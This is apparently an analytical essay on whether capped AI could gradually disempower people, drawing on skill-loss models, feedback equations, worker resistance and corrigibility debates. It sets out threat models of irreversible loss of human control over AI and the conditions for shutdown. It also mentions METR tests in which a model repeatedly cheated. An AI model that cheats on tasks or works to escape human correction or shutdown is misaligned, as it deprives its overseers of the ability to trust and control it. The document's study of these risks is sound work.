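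In simulations, people keep more than 80% of full skill when *K* is below 0.80, 59% when it is 0.85, and only 16% when it is 0.90. Park and colleagues list the fixed *K* as a limitation of their model, but it makes the model unusually suitable for thinking about a training cap. If the model is right, freezing AI slightly above the threshold would still let skills collapse.

It is very unclear which side of the threshold existing models are on. Park and colleagues divide AI's scores on four tests, mostly professional exams, by human experts' scores, which gives 0.96 for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The much newer Claude Fable 5.2 would get about 0.41 on the Remote Labor Index, where professionals' own work sets the standard. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, since existing data support their model's rates of forgetting but not the sudden collapse it predicts.

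They also claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their equation suggests a faster recovery. If delegation stopped completely and ε were 0.01, skill would rise from nothing to half its maximum in about 4.6/α. A beginner with a tenth of full skill would need almost as long, 4.3/α, to reach nine-tenths, so relearning would take centuries only if ordinary training did too. The harder problem is getting institutions to stop delegating while AI is still cheaper.

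Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show why this could depend on how people decide what to delegate. If a person always delegates a fixed share *p* of her tasks, her skill settles at:

(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

Here Δ is the strength of forgetting compared with learning. With Δ at 2, a claims handler who delegates a fifth of her work keeps 67% of full skill, and one who delegates half keeps 33%. But if she delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does, and less whenever it does worse, she eventually either does everything herself with full skill or delegates everything and loses the skill entirely.

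Her starting point determines which of these happens. If she begins as skilled as the AI, at level θ, and Δ is again 2, the tipping point is (1 − θ) ÷ (1 + θ). She becomes dependent if she starts by delegating more than 33% of her work to an AI at 0.5, or more than 11% to an AI at 0.8. A cap would stop the tipping point from falling further, but it wouldn't help someone who had already passed it. A rule that fixed the share of claims she had to settle herself would remove the tipping point.

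Such rules might have to be quite strict. In Park and colleagues' simulations with *K* at 0.90, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubles the skill they keep, but only to 31%. Making them do two-fifths without AI raises it to 53%.

There is little direct evidence from offices. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey in which daily AI users reported the most deference to AI and the most difficulty working without it. People who struggle with a task may use AI more, so this doesn't establish that AI weakened their skills. To have influence, people also need the authority to use their skills, which Australia's aged-care assessors lost.

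### How losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. For example, insurers that save on wages by automating claims could spend some of the money fighting a bill that would require human review. A government that collects less tax from workers would have less reason to resist the insurers. Voters might ask a chatbot what the bill would do, and some would already consider human claims handlers old-fashioned.

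Kulveit's LessWrong post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* discusses how researchers who study one of these systems often assume another will make up for what people lose in it. An economist might assume that the state will tax AI and share out the money, while a political scientist might assume that citizens will keep enough economic power to influence the state. Both assumptions could fail if AI weakens both systems at once.

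How far the losses go depends on the strength of the feedback. As a simple illustration, suppose delegation directly costs people a share *a* of their influence in each system. Every further point they lose elsewhere costs them another *b* points, while resistance wins back *c* points for every point lost. The total loss *L* in each system is then:

*L* = *a* + *bL* − *cL*, so *L* = *a* ÷ (1 − *b* + *c*)

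With a direct loss of 10%, feedback of 0.5 and no resistance, people eventually lose 20% of their influence. With feedback of 0.9, they lose all of it. If they also win back 0.4 points for every point lost, the loss is 20% again. A small amount of delegation could therefore be enough to disempower people if feedback is strong and resistance weak. A cap would limit the direct loss but might not affect the feedback much. Nobody has measured any of these three quantities for a whole society.

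### Why it might take much stronger AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI could disempower people. In their argument, people lose influence because these improvements eventually make machines more competitive than humans in nearly every role, including work, decision-making, art and even companionship. A cap could stop the improvements well before that point, so the argument doesn't show that existing models would be enough.

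Until then, people can still reverse what AI does. Shareholders can replace a board, customers can change insurers, and parliaments can restore human review, as Australia's Senate has tried to do in aged care. But noticing a problem is not always enough to fix it. A chief executive who finds that her company's model treats claimants unfairly can switch it off, but if her competitors keep theirs, she will lose business and most claimants will be no better off.

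A law that binds every insurer would solve her problem, and insurance is fairly easy to regulate because companies need a licence to sell it. Governments would find it harder to restrain military or industrial AI when rival countries don't. But a world with a working training cap would already have a treaty, inspectors and some experience of enforcing limits on rivals. Governments might be able to build on these, although checking how people use a model is much harder than checking whether they are training one.

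People may also keep influence without doing paid work. One reader of *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to production. Another answered that those who do contribute care about their relatives. But a third thought that rulers give citizens only as much as suits them, and cited Belarus, where people protested after Alexander Lukashenko's disputed election but had no bargaining power.

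Pensioners in democracies have plenty of influence, which is good evidence that a person doesn't need a job to have it. It is weaker evidence about a society where hardly anyone works, because today's pensioners live among voters who work and expect to retire themselves. The models allowed under a cap would probably leave society much closer to today's, since employers would still need people for most physical work and for the bottleneck tasks that AI can't do.

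Governments would also still need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Replacing them would take many reliable robots as well as better models.

### Whether society would push back

In terms of the equation above, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include *b* but leave out *c*, as if people were onlookers. Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier groups did.

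AI might provoke resistance even where it has done little harm, because people respond to what they believe is happening. Jedlička points out that whether the public blames AI for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Countries would also react differently. The European Union has a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. Disempowerment might therefore advance quickly in one place and stall or reverse in another.

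But resistance has often failed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. AI's owners, employees and anyone else whose living depended on it would also defend it. And people can become locked into a technology for reasons that have little to do with its quality. For example, much of America's railway network adopted its standard gauge partly because the Union won the Civil War.

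Kulveit and colleagues also reply that AI could help security forces suppress a revolt. Strikes would also lose their power as AI took over more of the work. If people settle 60% of an insurer's claims, a strike holds up 60% of them, but if people settle 5%, the company may hardly notice. Resistance therefore works best while delegation is only partial. Under a cap, the electricians and engineers who keep data centres running could still stop the machines by striking.

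The bigger doubt is whether people would want to resist. The Luddites could see the looms that threatened their wages, but relative disempowerment need not make anyone poorer, so voters may not notice that they have lost power until they try to change something.

### Whether correctable AI would solve the problem

Some AI safety researchers argue in online forums that disempowerment would no longer be a problem if AI stayed "corrigible", meaning that its user could always change its aims or switch it off. They say such an AI would extend what its user can do, as an artificial limb does, whereas a less obedient system would choose for itself how to reach the user's goal. People who delegated work to a corrigible AI would therefore keep their power and might gain more.

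One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI might not help people solve problems that require cooperation. Two countries in an arms race could each have a loyal AI diplomat and still fail to agree. The co-author compared people's future to that of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have loyal human representatives, but the city keeps growing, rents keep rising, and eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land. The co-author was not certain of this, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

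The monkey comparison seems less apt under a cap, because permitted models are not as far beyond people as people are beyond monkeys. But the cooperation problem doesn't require very intelligent AI. An insurer's model could obey every correction, and the insurer could still be unable to afford to switch it off while its rivals kept using theirs.

It also matters who can correct the AI. A claims model that obeys the insurer gives the customer no power, and a benefits system that obeys a minister may be very hard for a claimant to challenge. Correctable AI would therefore protect its owners' influence much better than everyone else's. It would still be valuable, because a parliament or court that can give orders to the owners could then rely on the AI to carry them out. METR's tests, in which a model repeatedly cheated, are a reason not to assume that AI will follow even its owners' orders.

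### What freezing AI's abilities would change

A cap would give people time to learn which work they should keep. Regulators could study the same models for years instead of starting again with every release, and courts could build up case law on them. 80,000 Hours lists several measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, including required human oversight, higher taxes on revenue from AI, and cultural norms that support human decision-making. Norms tend to change slowly, so they might benefit most from a long pause in AI progress.

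During the same years, however, institutions would become more dependent. Robodebt lasted a little over four years. If 15% of claims handlers left each year and nobody replaced them, a government that took that long to reverse a bad claims system would have lost about half its experienced staff. One that acted within a year could probably return the work to people fairly easily.

A freeze therefore helps most if institutions act early to preserve their ability to reverse course. An insurer could keep a small team that settles a random sample of claims without AI. The team would maintain its skills, and comparing its decisions with the model's would reveal some of the model's mistakes. Without a legal requirement, competition would push firms to cut such teams, because they cost money every year and may not prove useful for a decade.

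A cap would also remove one possible source of help. According to 80,000 Hours, some people expect the problem to solve itself because advanced AI would help humanity navigate it. Permitted models could still help people draft laws and look for signs of lost influence, but society couldn't count on help from much more capable models while the cap lasted. If the cap later ended, stronger models would arrive in a society that had spent years getting used to delegation. By then, it might have better laws, or far fewer people able to do the work it had delegated.

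### Three outcomes and what each requires

People sometimes use "disempowerment" for anything from layoffs to a permanent loss of human control, which require very different levels of AI.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Capability it seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| Job disruption | Employers need fewer people in some occupations | Reliable work on part of a job |
| Relative disempowerment | People's share of influence falls across society, even if they live well | Acceptable decisions in many important fields, including some that need judgement |
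| Irreversible loss of control | People can't regain their influence even if most of them try | Replacement of the people who could enforce a reversal, including those who do physical work |

Job disruption requires the least delegation, because an employer can reduce staff without automating anyone's whole job. Workers who lose their jobs may find other work, and those who remain may gain influence, so disruption alone doesn't amount to disempowerment.

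It is harder to say how capable AI must be to cause relative disempowerment. In one agency, software as simple as Robodebt's can be enough. Across a whole society, AI would have to make acceptable decisions in many fields, because people who lost influence in one could otherwise use their influence in others to recover it. It wouldn't have to match the best experts. People working with AI could also displace those who work without it well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* argues that as a system excludes people, they have fewer ways to express their values through it.

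How capable AI must be to disempower people also depends on feedback and resistance. Models that can do only routine office work might be enough if losses of human influence in the economy, state and culture strongly reinforce one another. But if people resist effectively, AI would probably need the judgement that current models lack, so that institutions could do without the experienced staff who are most able to object.

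An irreversible loss of control seems to require far more than partial delegation. If people still run the power stations, make the chips and patrol the streets, they can shut down an AI system, though doing so might be very expensive. Shutdown would become impossible only if machines did these jobs and maintained themselves, which would take capable robots and AI that could handle nearly everything people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that control can fail with more limited AI, if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. But people would usually have a good chance of recovering from such a failure.

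A small group of people might be able to use less capable AI to disempower everyone else. A government that used models for surveillance might stay in power for a very long time, but its citizens could regain their influence if enough of its police refused orders.
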